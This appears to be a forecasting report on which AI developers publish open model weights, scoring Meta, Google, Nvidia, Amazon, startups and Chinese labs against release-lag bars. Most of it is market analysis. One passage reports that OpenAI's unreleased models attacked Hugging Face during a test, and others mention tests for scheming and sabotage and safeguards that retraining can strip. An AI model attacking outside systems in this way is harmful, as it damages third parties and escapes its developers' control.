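RedMonk's percentage also counts every model equally. Each of IBM's Granite models, which have at most 30 billion parameters and do specific business tasks, counts as much as Kimi K3. This is reasonable for RedMonk, which is describing the market to people choosing between models, but only models that clear the bar are relevant to an estimate of frontier releases.

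A share of developers is better, as long as it covers only capable ones. Otherwise every university group that publishes a small model raises the share without making a frontier release any more likely. The number of releasers should appear beside the share. One releaser out of four developers and three out of twelve are both 25%, but an agreement to keep the weights private would require persuading one developer in the first case and three in the second.

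### OpenAI under each rule

The table scores OpenAI as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Does OpenAI count as a releaser? | Deciding fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any model, ever | Yes | GPT-2, gpt-oss and others |
| Any model in the past twelve months | Yes | Privacy Filter, April 2026 |
| A flagship, ever | Yes | GPT-1 and GPT-2 |
| The current flagship | No | GPT-6.2 Astra is closed |
| A promise is enough | No, but yes in spring 2025 | Altman announced an open model four months before publishing it |
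| Weights on the day of first availability | Yes for gpt-oss, no for any flagship since 2020 | OpenAI offered gpt-oss as a download from the start |
| Permissive licence | Yes | gpt-oss and Privacy Filter use Apache 2.0 |
| At least half of its models since July 2026 | No | At least eight closed language models and no known open ones |
| A model that clears the bar, published in the past twelve months and within six months of first availability, under any licence | No | Its only open model since December 2025 that it is known to have published is Privacy Filter |

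The last rule would have been harder to apply in August 2025. OpenAI reported that the larger gpt-oss model outperformed o3-mini, then six months old, on several tests. It may therefore have met a six-month threshold, but it probably missed a three-month one because OpenAI's stronger o3 had been out since April. Someone making the estimate then could reasonably have counted OpenAI as a releaser.

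OpenAI is therefore sometimes willing to release weights, but its history suggests that it does so only when larger or stronger models exist. It published gpt-oss in the same month as GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept closed, and it published the full GPT-2 only after larger models had appeared elsewhere. Since it began selling access to its models, it has not published the weights of the best one it had at the time.

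## Release records of the big technology firms

OpenAI earns its money by selling access to models. The big technology firms have other income: Meta and Google sell advertising, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, and Nvidia sells chips. They could afford to give a frontier model away, but under the recommended rule with a six-month bar, only Amazon clearly counts as a releaser. As of 3 December 2026, it had qualified for just two days.

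| Firm | Best model of its own | Strongest weights published in the past twelve months | Releaser under the rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Muse Wonder series, closed | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Yes at one year, probably not at six months |
| Google | Gemini, closed | Gemma 4 | Not at six months, unclear at one year |
| Amazon | Ergo, open | Ergo, December 2026 | Yes at six months |
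| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra, open | Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | Probably at one year, not at six months |
| Microsoft | None known near the frontier | None known near the frontier | No |
| IBM | Granite, open | Granite | No |
| Apple | None known near the frontier | None known near the frontier | Does not qualify |

The last column depends on how far behind the frontier each model was on the day the firm released its weights. If the limit is three months, none of the firms passes.

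### Meta's Llama models

Meta launched Llama in 2023. In March 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that people had downloaded it a billion times, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Meta's researchers had been publishing their work for much longer, though not always in full. Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) announces five models, but Meta released only "key components" of one, Chameleon, and limited their use to research.

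Meta's flagship Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is the most useful precedent for a forecast. On Raschka's index it was 71 days behind the closed models at release, so it would have been within even a three-month limit. No other firm in the table has come that close in recent years. But Meta was already taking longer to publish its models. RedMonk puts the delay for Llama 3.1 at 96 days, while some earlier Llama models came out on the day they were announced.

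Zuckerberg explained the policy that month in a letter calling open source AI "the path forward". He argued that closed AI concentrates power dangerously and that open models spread it more widely, according to remio's *Meta's First Closed-Source AI Model Arrives*. His commercial reasons were that Meta lost no revenue by publishing its models, because it did not sell access to them, and that it did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. The revenue reason stopped applying in 2026, when Meta began charging for its models through an API.

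In April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a larger one, Behemoth, which it called its most powerful yet. It never released Behemoth's weights. This does not count as a refusal under the rule, because Meta never offered Behemoth to the public in any form. Poor quality may have been the reason, since Meta's models that year "fell flat in Silicon Valley" (Griffin, 2026, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*).

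Zuckerberg's tone changed in July 2025, when he wrote in a memo on "personal superintelligence" that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. By then Meta was also spending far more on AI. It had invested $14 billion in Scale AI and recruited its head, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI unit, and it went on to commit hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. Safety and cost both gave Meta a reason to publish less, and its record doesn't show which mattered more.

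### Muse Spark

The new unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 without weights. Fortune (2026) noted that it was at first even less open than competitors' closed models, because people could use it only in Meta's own products and only selected partners had API access. RedMonk reports that Meta described the model as "not suitable for open sourcing". The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* links the decision to Meta's need to eventually earn back its spending. Wang nevertheless said that Meta had "plans to open-source future versions".

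Meta stopped releasing open weights with Muse Spark but resumed four months later. In the meantime, observers could reasonably have concluded that it had given up on them. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, written in mid-2026, describes Muse Spark as Meta's departure from the field and adds that five other major developers were still publishing weights.

On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a single graphics chip, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta trained it on Muse Spark's outputs, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Sources disagree about whether the weights were available that day. RedMonk describes them as "coming soon", but eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026), published the next day, reports that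 developers could already download them.

Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a newer version of its main model, "in the next few weeks" (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026), and released them 66 days later.

Zuckerberg published an essay of about 6,500 words with the August announcements. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he again warned against leaving control of advanced AI to a few companies, institutions or governments. He also argued that American open models should be the best in the world, and that the way to achieve this was to remove restrictions on American developers, including those on distillation, rather than ban foreign models.

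Mark Zuckerberg gave much the same warning about concentrated power in 2026 as in 2024, but in between Meta did not release the weights of a flagship model. His warning is therefore weak evidence about whether Meta will release the weights of its next one.

Meta's competitive position probably explains more. Constellation Research thinks Meta had noticed that customers' AI bills were rising and that they wanted to control their own models. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, written before the Spark weights came out, argues that publishing them would severely slow the revenue growth of Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on selling what Meta would give away. Sam Altman described a similar tactic in his 2022 email about discouraging new competitors. Meta can use it at less cost because most of its income comes from advertising.

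### What Meta had published by December 2026

Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models on 12 October 2026 and published the weights of Muse Spark Open three days later. The table gives the status of Meta's main models since 2024.

| Model | First announced or offered | Weights by 3 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | Published July 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Published at launch |
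| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (preview only) | Never published |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Not published in its original version |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Published |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By 5 August 2026 | Published 15 October as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | October 2026 | Not published |
| Muse Ember | November 2026 | None known |

Muse Spark Open is Spark 1.2 with extra safety training for use outside Meta's own controls, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). It has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two high-end Apple desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. Anyone can download the weights, but the licence places some limits on commercial use.

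Meta's release lag depends on which version it is measured from. Willison was testing Spark 1.2 by 5 August, which gives a lag of about ten weeks. Counting from the original Muse Spark in April gives 190 days, a week over the six-month limit. The rule applies to the version whose weights were released, so Meta passes. The estimator should still note the longer figure, since a company that assigns a new version number every month or two could always appear prompt.

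It is harder to tell whether the model was good enough. The original Muse Spark scored five points higher on the ECI than GPT-5, the leader in October 2025. Unless the safety training made Spark Open much less capable than the original, it was less than a year behind the frontier.

Meta's Spark Open probably missed a bar of six months behind the closed models, but not by much. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind them when it came out in July, so a model of the same standard would have been about six months behind by mid-October. According to Meta's own results, as Arab 48 reports them, Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test and Kimi K3 scored 85, though Spark Open did better on a test of choosing and using software tools. Meta also claimed only that Spark Open was the best American open-weight model.

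With Muse Wonder, Meta had a model that could compete with the best. In October, Artificial Analysis gave the stronger version, Wonder Full, 56 points on its Intelligence Index, second only to Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. Meta charges accordingly, selling the standard version through its API at the same price as Opus 5.5. It offers Wonder Full only to subscribers of its coding tool.

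Meta doesn't release a model's weights simply because the model is small, either. It has given away an 816-billion-parameter model but isn't known to have published the weights of Muse Ember, the smallest model in the same family. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Muse Ember as a model for routine work such as extracting data from documents. Meta charges $0.10 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for it, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model*.

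### Google's Gemini and Gemma

Google sells access to Gemini and keeps its weights closed, but it releases the weights of Gemma. RedMonk notes that Google makes Gemma by distilling Gemini, so the public gets some of Gemini's abilities in a model small enough that people can run it on their own hardware. Gemma 4 comes under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Gemma is far behind the frontier. In June 2026, Gemma 4 31B scored 39 on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54 and Claude Opus 4.8, then the best closed model, scored 61, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*. Kimi K2.6 had narrowly missed a six-month bar on the ECI a few days earlier, so Gemma, which was fifteen points lower on the Artificial Analysis index, would have missed it easily.

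It is less clear whether Gemma meets a one-year bar. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 33 on the same index, and OpenAI had reported that it came close to o4-mini, a smaller relative of o3. Gemma scored six points higher than gpt-oss, so it may have been about as good as o3, the best model of spring 2025. If so, Google would count as a releaser under a one-year bar for releasing a model that does not threaten its own sales at all. This would be very weak evidence about whether Google would release Gemini's weights.

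Google shares some of Meta's reasons to release weights. Its advertising business can also pay for models, and RedMonk adds that Google develops them partly to bring customers to its cloud. But Google has more to lose by publishing its best model because it already sells Gemini. Constellation Research adds that Google and Amazon have reason to be cautious because both have invested in the leading closed-model companies. According to RedMonk, fear of distillation also discourages American developers in general from releasing weights. Anyone can distil a model through its API, but the owner can watch for this and cut off the account, which it can't do when people run the weights themselves.

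### Nvidia's Nemotron

Nvidia publishes more about its models than Meta or Google. It releases the weights of its Nemotron models with training recipes and much of the training data. The earlier Nemotron models were often adaptations of Meta's Llama, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Open Models To Power High-Efficiency Agentic AI* notes, so they show little about Nvidia's own ability to train a frontier model. Nemotron 3, which Nvidia introduced in December 2025, is a more serious attempt to train one. The largest version, Nemotron 3 Ultra, followed in June 2026 with about 550 billion parameters.

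Nvidia says it releases models openly because this helps others to build. Nvidia (2025) quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calling open innovation "the foundation of AI progress". The company also has a commercial interest, since people who run or train their own models need chips. Interconnects argues that this explains why Nvidia publishes data and code as well as weights. A company that can repeat the whole training process may become a large hardware customer, whereas one that buys access to models from OpenAI or Anthropic lets them choose the chips.

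Interconnects puts Nvidia's reported spending on the effort at $26 billion. That is many times the cost of developing one leading model. Infobae's *Nvidia lanzará en 2027 Nemotron 4, una IA de código abierto* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also committed more than $100 billion over five years to data-centre and cloud capacity of its own, which it says it will "increasingly" use to train open models. Only part of that capacity is for open models, so the $100 billion is not a budget for Nemotron.

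The results don't yet match the spending. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 48 on the June index, the highest of any American open-weight model at the time, but six points behind Kimi K2.6 and thirteen behind Claude Opus 4.8. In Nvidia's published comparison, Nemotron came first among four open models at following instructions, but it solved 54% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding test, while Kimi K2.6 solved 67%. Nvidia puts more emphasis on speed, claiming that Nemotron produces text five times faster than other open models of its class.

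Nemotron 3 Ultra therefore missed the six-month bar in June but probably passed the one-year bar, since it was far ahead of gpt-oss-120b. By December it almost certainly missed the one-year bar too, because even Kimi K2.6 was weaker than Gemini 3 Pro, which was more than a year old by then. Nvidia has since introduced Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, but Super is the middle size, and the previous Super scored only 36 in June.

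Nemotron 4, which Nvidia announced on 1 December 2026, could change this. Nvidia expects to release the middle size, Super, in early 2027 and the larger Ultra after that, but neither is out yet. Nemotron 3 Ultra was also due early in the year, according to HotHardware, but arrived in June.

Nvidia is developing Nemotron 4 with a coalition it launched in March 2026. The partners include Mistral, Nous Research, the search company Perplexity and the South Korean internet company Naver, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*. They contribute data and expertise, but Tom's Hardware sees them less as co-authors than as companies with a stake in the success of open models. The coalition should therefore count as one developer, Nvidia, and a member such as Mistral should count separately only for models it trains itself.

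Unlike Google, Nvidia would very probably release the weights of a frontier model if it had one, but it hasn't shown that it can train one. Its willingness depends on open models bringing it profits. Interconnects warns that this has to happen within a few years, or open models may become cheaper, specialised tools while companies with closed models keep the most valuable work.

### Amazon's change of course

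In late 2025 Amazon looked like the firm least likely to release the weights of a strong model. Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, told analysts, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." According to RedMonk, he was making a general point that open-weight models are expensive to develop and many have no obvious revenue to cover that expense.

A year later Amazon published Ergo. On the day its weights came out, it was 175 days behind the frontier on Raschka's index, just within a six-month limit. As far as is known, it is also Amazon's best model, so this counts as releasing a current flagship.

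Garman's remark may still describe how Amazon thinks. Ergo may not have cost billions, and Amazon had no leading model of its own whose sales it could damage. It can also charge customers for the computing power they use to run an open model. None of this was obvious beforehand, and in August 2026 Constellation Research was still explaining why Amazon was not doing more with open models. An executive's statement of principle is weaker evidence for a forecast than a release, and a single release is also weak evidence. Amazon hasn't yet had to decide whether to publish a model that leads the field.

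### Microsoft, IBM and Apple

Microsoft signed the open letter in favour of open weights, but it has little of its own near the frontier to release. It publishes the weights of its Phi models, which are small by design. When it began testing a larger model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, it put the model into Copilot and gave selected testers API access instead of publishing the weights. It has relied mainly on OpenAI for the most capable models, and had invested more than $13 billion in the company by April 2025, according to PYMNTS. Microsoft also adapts other developers' open models, and Infobae lists it among the companies that improved earlier Nemotron models by retraining them on their own data.

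It is hard to judge how likely Microsoft is to release model weights. Microsoft loses nothing by generally supporting open weights while its best models are small or belong to someone else, and it kept its one well-known larger model closed.

IBM publishes its small Granite models, which customers often run on their own machines. IBM can recover the cost by selling consulting and software, and RedMonk points out that a client using Granite is tied more closely to IBM than one using another company's model. IBM will very likely keep publishing such models. It is less clear whether it would publish a frontier model, because, like Tarn Labs in its early years, it has never had to make that decision.

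Apple has no known model within a year of the frontier, so it isn't included in the count. It does benefit from other companies' releases, which give people who want to run large models at home a reason to buy its most powerful desktop computers. Meta, for example, adapted Muse Spark Open to run on those computers.

### Current flagships and smaller siblings

Three of the seven firms, Amazon, Nvidia and IBM, have published the weights of the best general model they are known to have. Of these three models, only Amazon's was within six months of the frontier. Only Meta and Google, of the seven, have a model within three months of the frontier, and neither has published that model's weights.

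Google and Microsoft release the weights only of smaller models related to their flagships, and Apple has no flagship to score. Meta is harder to classify because it has released both a smaller model of this kind, Muse Glimmer, and Muse Spark Open, a recent version of the model line that Wonder replaced as Meta's flagship. Muse Spark Open gives the public much more than Google's Gemma does, because it is close to the best model Meta was selling a few months earlier.

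The timing suggests that Meta may be willing to publish a model once it has a better one to sell, though it has done so only once with the Muse family. Wang says work has begun on models larger than Wonder. If Meta follows the same pattern, it could release Wonder's weights when one of those models is ready. To count under the rule, the weights would have to appear by 12 April 2027, and Wonder would have to be close enough to the frontier on that day.

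## Release records of venture-backed startups outside China

Startups have to fund their models from sales and investors' money, whereas Meta can pay for open models out of its advertising income. Startups have still made opposite decisions about releasing their weights. Anthropic, which had the best public model in early December 2026, has never released any weights. Mistral, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI and Arcee release the weights of their best models, though none of these models is within six months of the frontier. xAI has released the weights of old models but not of its newer ones.

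| Company | Best model | Strongest weights published | Releaser under the rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, closed | None | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | None offered | None | Does not qualify |
| xAI | Grok, closed | Grok-2, August 2025 | No |
| Cohere | None known near the frontier | Command A, March 2025 | No |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small, open | Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | Probably at one year, not at six months |
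| Mistral | Large 4, open | Large 4, October 2026 | Unclear at one year, not at six months |
| Reflection AI | Beam, open | Beam, October 2026 | Probably not, even at one year |
| Arcee | Trinity-Large-Thinking, open | Trinity-Large-Thinking, spring 2026 | Possibly at one year, not at six months |

### Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

According to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), Anthropic has "so far refused to release any open weight models". That includes its old and small models, so Anthropic has been more restrictive than OpenAI or Google.

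Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start in 2024, isn't known to have offered the public any model, open or closed. As with Meta's Behemoth, the estimator has nothing to score. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company could train a frontier model, so it belongs with the firms assigned a probability of joining the count.

### Anthropic's case for withholding weights

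In July 2026, while US officials were considering action against Chinese open-weight models, much of the industry signed an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the following weekend. According to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026), that left Anthropic as the last major AI developer not to have signed. Some people accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business.

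In a statement that Anthropic published a few days after the letter, Dario Amodei answered, "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers open weights irrelevant to this danger because the worst case may be a model that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

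His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because the publisher loses control of them. But he argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about this, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning such attacks.

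Amodei also supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stopping industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. He wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models such as those from startups and universities. He wants to use these tests to decide whether a particular open model is too dangerous, and he objects to the letter's assumption that broad access will help defenders.

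This is a reason to withhold a model that can do serious harm, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic has published none of its models. Anyone can already download models far stronger than Claude 2, which dates from 2023, so publishing it could hardly help an attacker. Amodei himself says that an open model without dangerous capabilities is a public good. Safety is therefore probably not Anthropic's only reason. It may not want competitors to study how it builds models, or it may see little to gain.

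### The critics' reply

The critics mostly argue that Anthropic's position serves its business. Axios reports that David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, is among those who say scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. He means that rules presented as safety measures could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

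Masnick focuses on distillation. He argues that training on another model's answers is learning from observation, and that calling it theft is nonsense. He also finds the complaint hypocritical, since the leading companies trained on whatever text they could get, and Anthropic had to pay authors a large settlement over a library of pirated books. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a similar point and adds that Anthropic sells its models to the US government for defence work, so Anthropic's argument about China is really about which state should have the capability. The firm writes that this may be right as American policy, "but it is not a safety argument".

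Mishcon de Reya also brings up the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's unreleased models carried out during a test. The attack is good evidence that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe, but much weaker evidence that publishing them would be safe. Amodei's proposed tests would also apply to closed models.

The critics are right that Anthropic could benefit without any ban. A company that hosts its own model can pass a mandatory safety test more easily because its safeguards stay in place. Limits on distillation would also hurt Anthropic's open competitors more than Anthropic. But the difference in safeguards is real, so Amodei's argument may be sound even though it suits his company. He accepts that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says that protecting them has never been his goal.

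Concern about misuse and the wish to protect sales both give Anthropic a reason to keep its next flagship's weights closed, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which motive is stronger. The difference would matter more if a future Claude model passed every safety test, because a company worried only about misuse might then publish the weights, while one protecting its sales would not. Anthropic hasn't released the weights of even its harmless old models, so the chance that it will release those of a frontier model in the next year is probably close to zero.

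### xAI's old models and Cohere's licence

xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of SpaceX, started out more openly. In March 2024 Musk announced that it would publish Grok-1, and the weights appeared within a week under the Apache 2.0 licence. Grok-1 had 314 billion parameters and had been available to users of the social network X for about four months. It was still xAI's best public model, although the company announced Grok-1.5 later that month.

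xAI took much longer with Grok-2. In February 2025 Musk said that its weights would follow once Grok 3 was stable, which he expected to take a few months. They came out in August 2025, a year after Grok-2's launch and a month after Grok 4's, under a custom licence with commercial limits. Musk then said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, or around February 2026. xAI isn't known to have published it.

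Musk kept his first promise promptly, kept the second late and apparently hasn't kept the third. Even if he does, publishing models a year or more after launch would exceed the six-month limit on release lag.

The Canadian company Cohere released the weights of Command R+, with 104 billion parameters, in April 2024 and Command A, with 111 billion, in March 2025. Each was its flagship model at the time. The licence forbids commercial use, so researchers can work with the weights for free but businesses have to pay Cohere. These releases would count under the recommended rule, which ignores licence terms, but Cohere has no model known to be near the frontier.

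### Mistral Large 4

Mistral, based in Paris, offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the weights were due on 27 October, while news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral had promised them by the end of the month. They appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, which was two days late by the first report but on time by the second.

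Mistral released the weights of a better version of Large 4 than the one it had previewed. Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does, raised the model's score on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them at a time.

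Mistral Large 4 has a stricter licence than the company's previous large model, Large 3. Large 3, from December 2025, has 675 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, according to heise online's *Mistral 3*. Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026 with 128 billion parameters, came under a modified MIT licence, according to the model index labindex. Large 4's licence is another variant of MIT, and anyone who wants to offer the model to others as a service needs a separate commercial agreement with Mistral.

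That condition seems to affect who can use the model in practice. In a late November list from Artificial Analysis, Mistral was the only company hosting Large 4, while five companies were hosting Reflection's Beam. Most users of Large 4 therefore depend on Mistral much as they would with a closed model, though Large 4 still counts as a release under the rule.

Mistral says it is committed to building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly, but it kept the first Mistral Large closed in 2024 and Mistral Medium 3 closed in 2025. According to news.at, it also gives a specialised version of Large 4 only to selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense. Mistral accepts that the public version of Large 4 could make real attacks easier. It says the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, though retraining could weaken those refusals.

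### Reflection's Beam and Arcee's Trinity

Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars to become America's leading open developer before it had published a flagship model. It introduced Beam on 5 October 2026, gave a small group early access, and promised to publish the weights later that month. It released them on Hugging Face on 16 October (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). Reflection also released code for fine-tuning the model and tools for checking how fine-tuning changes its safeguards.

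Reflection's Beam has 501 billion parameters, uses 23 billion at a time and is released under the Apache 2.0 license. In August, FutureSearch estimated that Reflection would most likely publish its flagship around January 2027, partly because the company had been saying "later this year" since February. Beam came out at the early edge of the forecast's 80% range.

Mistral and Reflection both kept their October promises, while Musk's promise about Grok 3 is apparently still unfulfilled. A promise to release a model people can already try, on a date a few weeks away, seems to be much better evidence than a promise about a model the company might publish in six months.

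Arcee used to mainly adapt other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3. It has since trained its own, and in spring 2026 it released Trinity-Large-Thinking, a text-only model with 399 billion parameters, under an Apache 2.0 licence that VentureBeat calls "uncompromisingly open". Arcee described it as the strongest open model ever released outside China. Data Phoenix reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.6 on two tests of customer service for airlines and telecom companies. Two such narrow tests are weak evidence of general ability, and Arcee's other comparisons were with Chinese open models rather than the best closed ones.

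### How Thinking Machines decides what to release

Thinking Machines, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) gives the model's size as 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active at a time. Two weeks later the company explained how it decides whether to publish weights.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) sets out a procedure for assessing whether a model is safe and whether society's defences are ready. To assess safety, the company tests what harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people could use it for them, and what happens when someone removes its safeguards. To assess defences, it considers, for instance, whether organisations can patch their software early and catch attacks in progress. Defenders need access to capable models to prepare,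 but wider access also helps attackers. Thinking Machines therefore plans to release powerful models in stages, which could include monitored API access, fine-tuning on its own servers and access for vetted defenders. At each stage it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

Thinking Machines ran its own tests on Inkling and hired four outside organisations to run others. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous it could become. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

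The procedure had more effect on the release of Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that the model would at first be available only through Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. The company planned to publish the weights under Apache 2.0 the next week, after outside safety tests. By 22 November, Artificial Analysis listed the model as one that anyone can download, and three other companies were hosting it. The release lag was therefore at most seventeen days.

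So far, Thinking Machines has applied its procedure only to models weaker than other open ones. Moonshot had published the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro the day before Inkling 2 Small came out, so it was easy to argue that another, weaker model would add little risk. That argument wouldn't apply to a model that led the field. Thinking Machines doubts that society would be safer if open weights gave everyone superhuman hacking skills, and says that it may hold a model back until defences improve. It is probably less likely to release a frontier model than its perfect record suggests.

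The comparison with existing models has another weakness. If every developer asks only whether its model is more dangerous than what people can already download, one careless release makes it easier for other developers to justify theirs.

Amodei and Thinking Machines disagree less than their release records suggest. Both want thorough testing before release, and both think training may be able to separate dangerous knowledge from general ability, though neither considers this problem solved. Amodei wants governments to require the tests, while Thinking Machines currently sets its own standard for passing.

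### How far the open startups are from the frontier

In November, Artificial Analysis listed scores for models from three of the four open startups on the same version of its Intelligence Index. Inkling 2 Small scored 31, Mistral Large 4 scored 26 and Beam scored 18. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 later that month.

Beam is thirteen points behind Inkling 2 Small on the newer version of the index. FutureSearch gives Beam a score of 30, close to Inkling 2 Small's 31, but Beam's score comes from an older version.

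Converting the scores into months behind the frontier is harder. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is probably less than a year behind, scored 32 on the same list. Inkling 2 Small scored 31, so Thinking Machines probably meets a one-year bar too, which would move it from the firms that might join the count to the developers already in it. It falls well short of a six-month bar.

In Mistral's comparison, Mistral Large 4 matches GLM-5.3 on Artificial Analysis's coding index but trails it by six points on the general index. It might meet a one-year bar for coding but miss one for general ability.

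Beam's ranking depends heavily on the test. On an older version of Terminal-Bench it scored 80.1, almost the same as GLM-5.2's 81.0, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). On the newer, harder version, Mistral reports 3% for Beam and 41% for Large 4. Mistral is a competitor and chose which tests to show, but Beam's low score on the general index is consistent with this result. Beam is probably more than a year behind the frontier.

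That list has no score for Trinity-Large-Thinking. Arcee compared it with Kimi K2.5, which was slightly weaker than GPT-5. If Trinity was about as good as Kimi K2.5, it was within a year of the frontier when it came out but well over a year behind by December.

### Startups that stop training

A startup can also stop being an open frontier developer without ever withholding its weights. In March 2024 the data-software company Databricks released DBRX, a 132-billion-parameter model that briefly outscored other open models on several tests. Meta released Llama 3 the following month, and Databricks never published a successor on the same scale.

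The most likely reason is that Databricks didn't need its own model. Customers can use its data management and analysis software with any good model. It made agreements in 2025 to offer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the November list from Artificial Analysis shows it hosting two open models from other companies, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Someone who predicted in 2024 that Databricks would publish its next leading model could have been right that it was willing to do so and still have overestimated the number of releases.

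Reflection has no other business to support it. FutureSearch estimates that it has raised about $4.6 billion and pays roughly $150 million a month to rent computing power from SpaceX, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. In about two and a half years, that rent alone would use up all the money Reflection has raised. FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection's revenue at the end of 2027 is only $60 million a year, and it gives the company an 11% chance of having the top open-weight model at any point before 2028. A larger Reflection model is reportedly due in early 2027. Nvidia has reportedly discussed buying the company, and if it does, the two would count as one developer.

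## Release records of Chinese developers

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 mostly came from China. Four Chinese developers, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, were probably within a year of the frontier in December, and each had published the weights of the best model it was known to have. But Chinese developers don't release every model they train. Alibaba kept its largest models closed until August 2026, Baidu published one flagship and apparently kept the next one closed, and ByteDance isn't known to have published a flagship at all.

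| Developer | Latest known flagship | Weights public by 4 December 2026? | Release lag | Licence | Artificial Analysis score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | 12 days | Custom | 47, best model 65 (November) |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | Yes | None | MIT | 45, best model 58 (October) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Yes, without some features | About four weeks from preview | Custom | 58, fifth overall (August) |
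| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Yes | Not established | Custom | 32, best model 65 (November) |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Yes | Not established | MIT | Not compared |
| MiniMax | M4 | Promised | Pending | Not announced | None yet |
| Tencent | Hy4 | Not confirmed | – | Not confirmed | Not compared |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 | None known | – | Closed | Not compared |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 | None known | – | Closed | Not compared |

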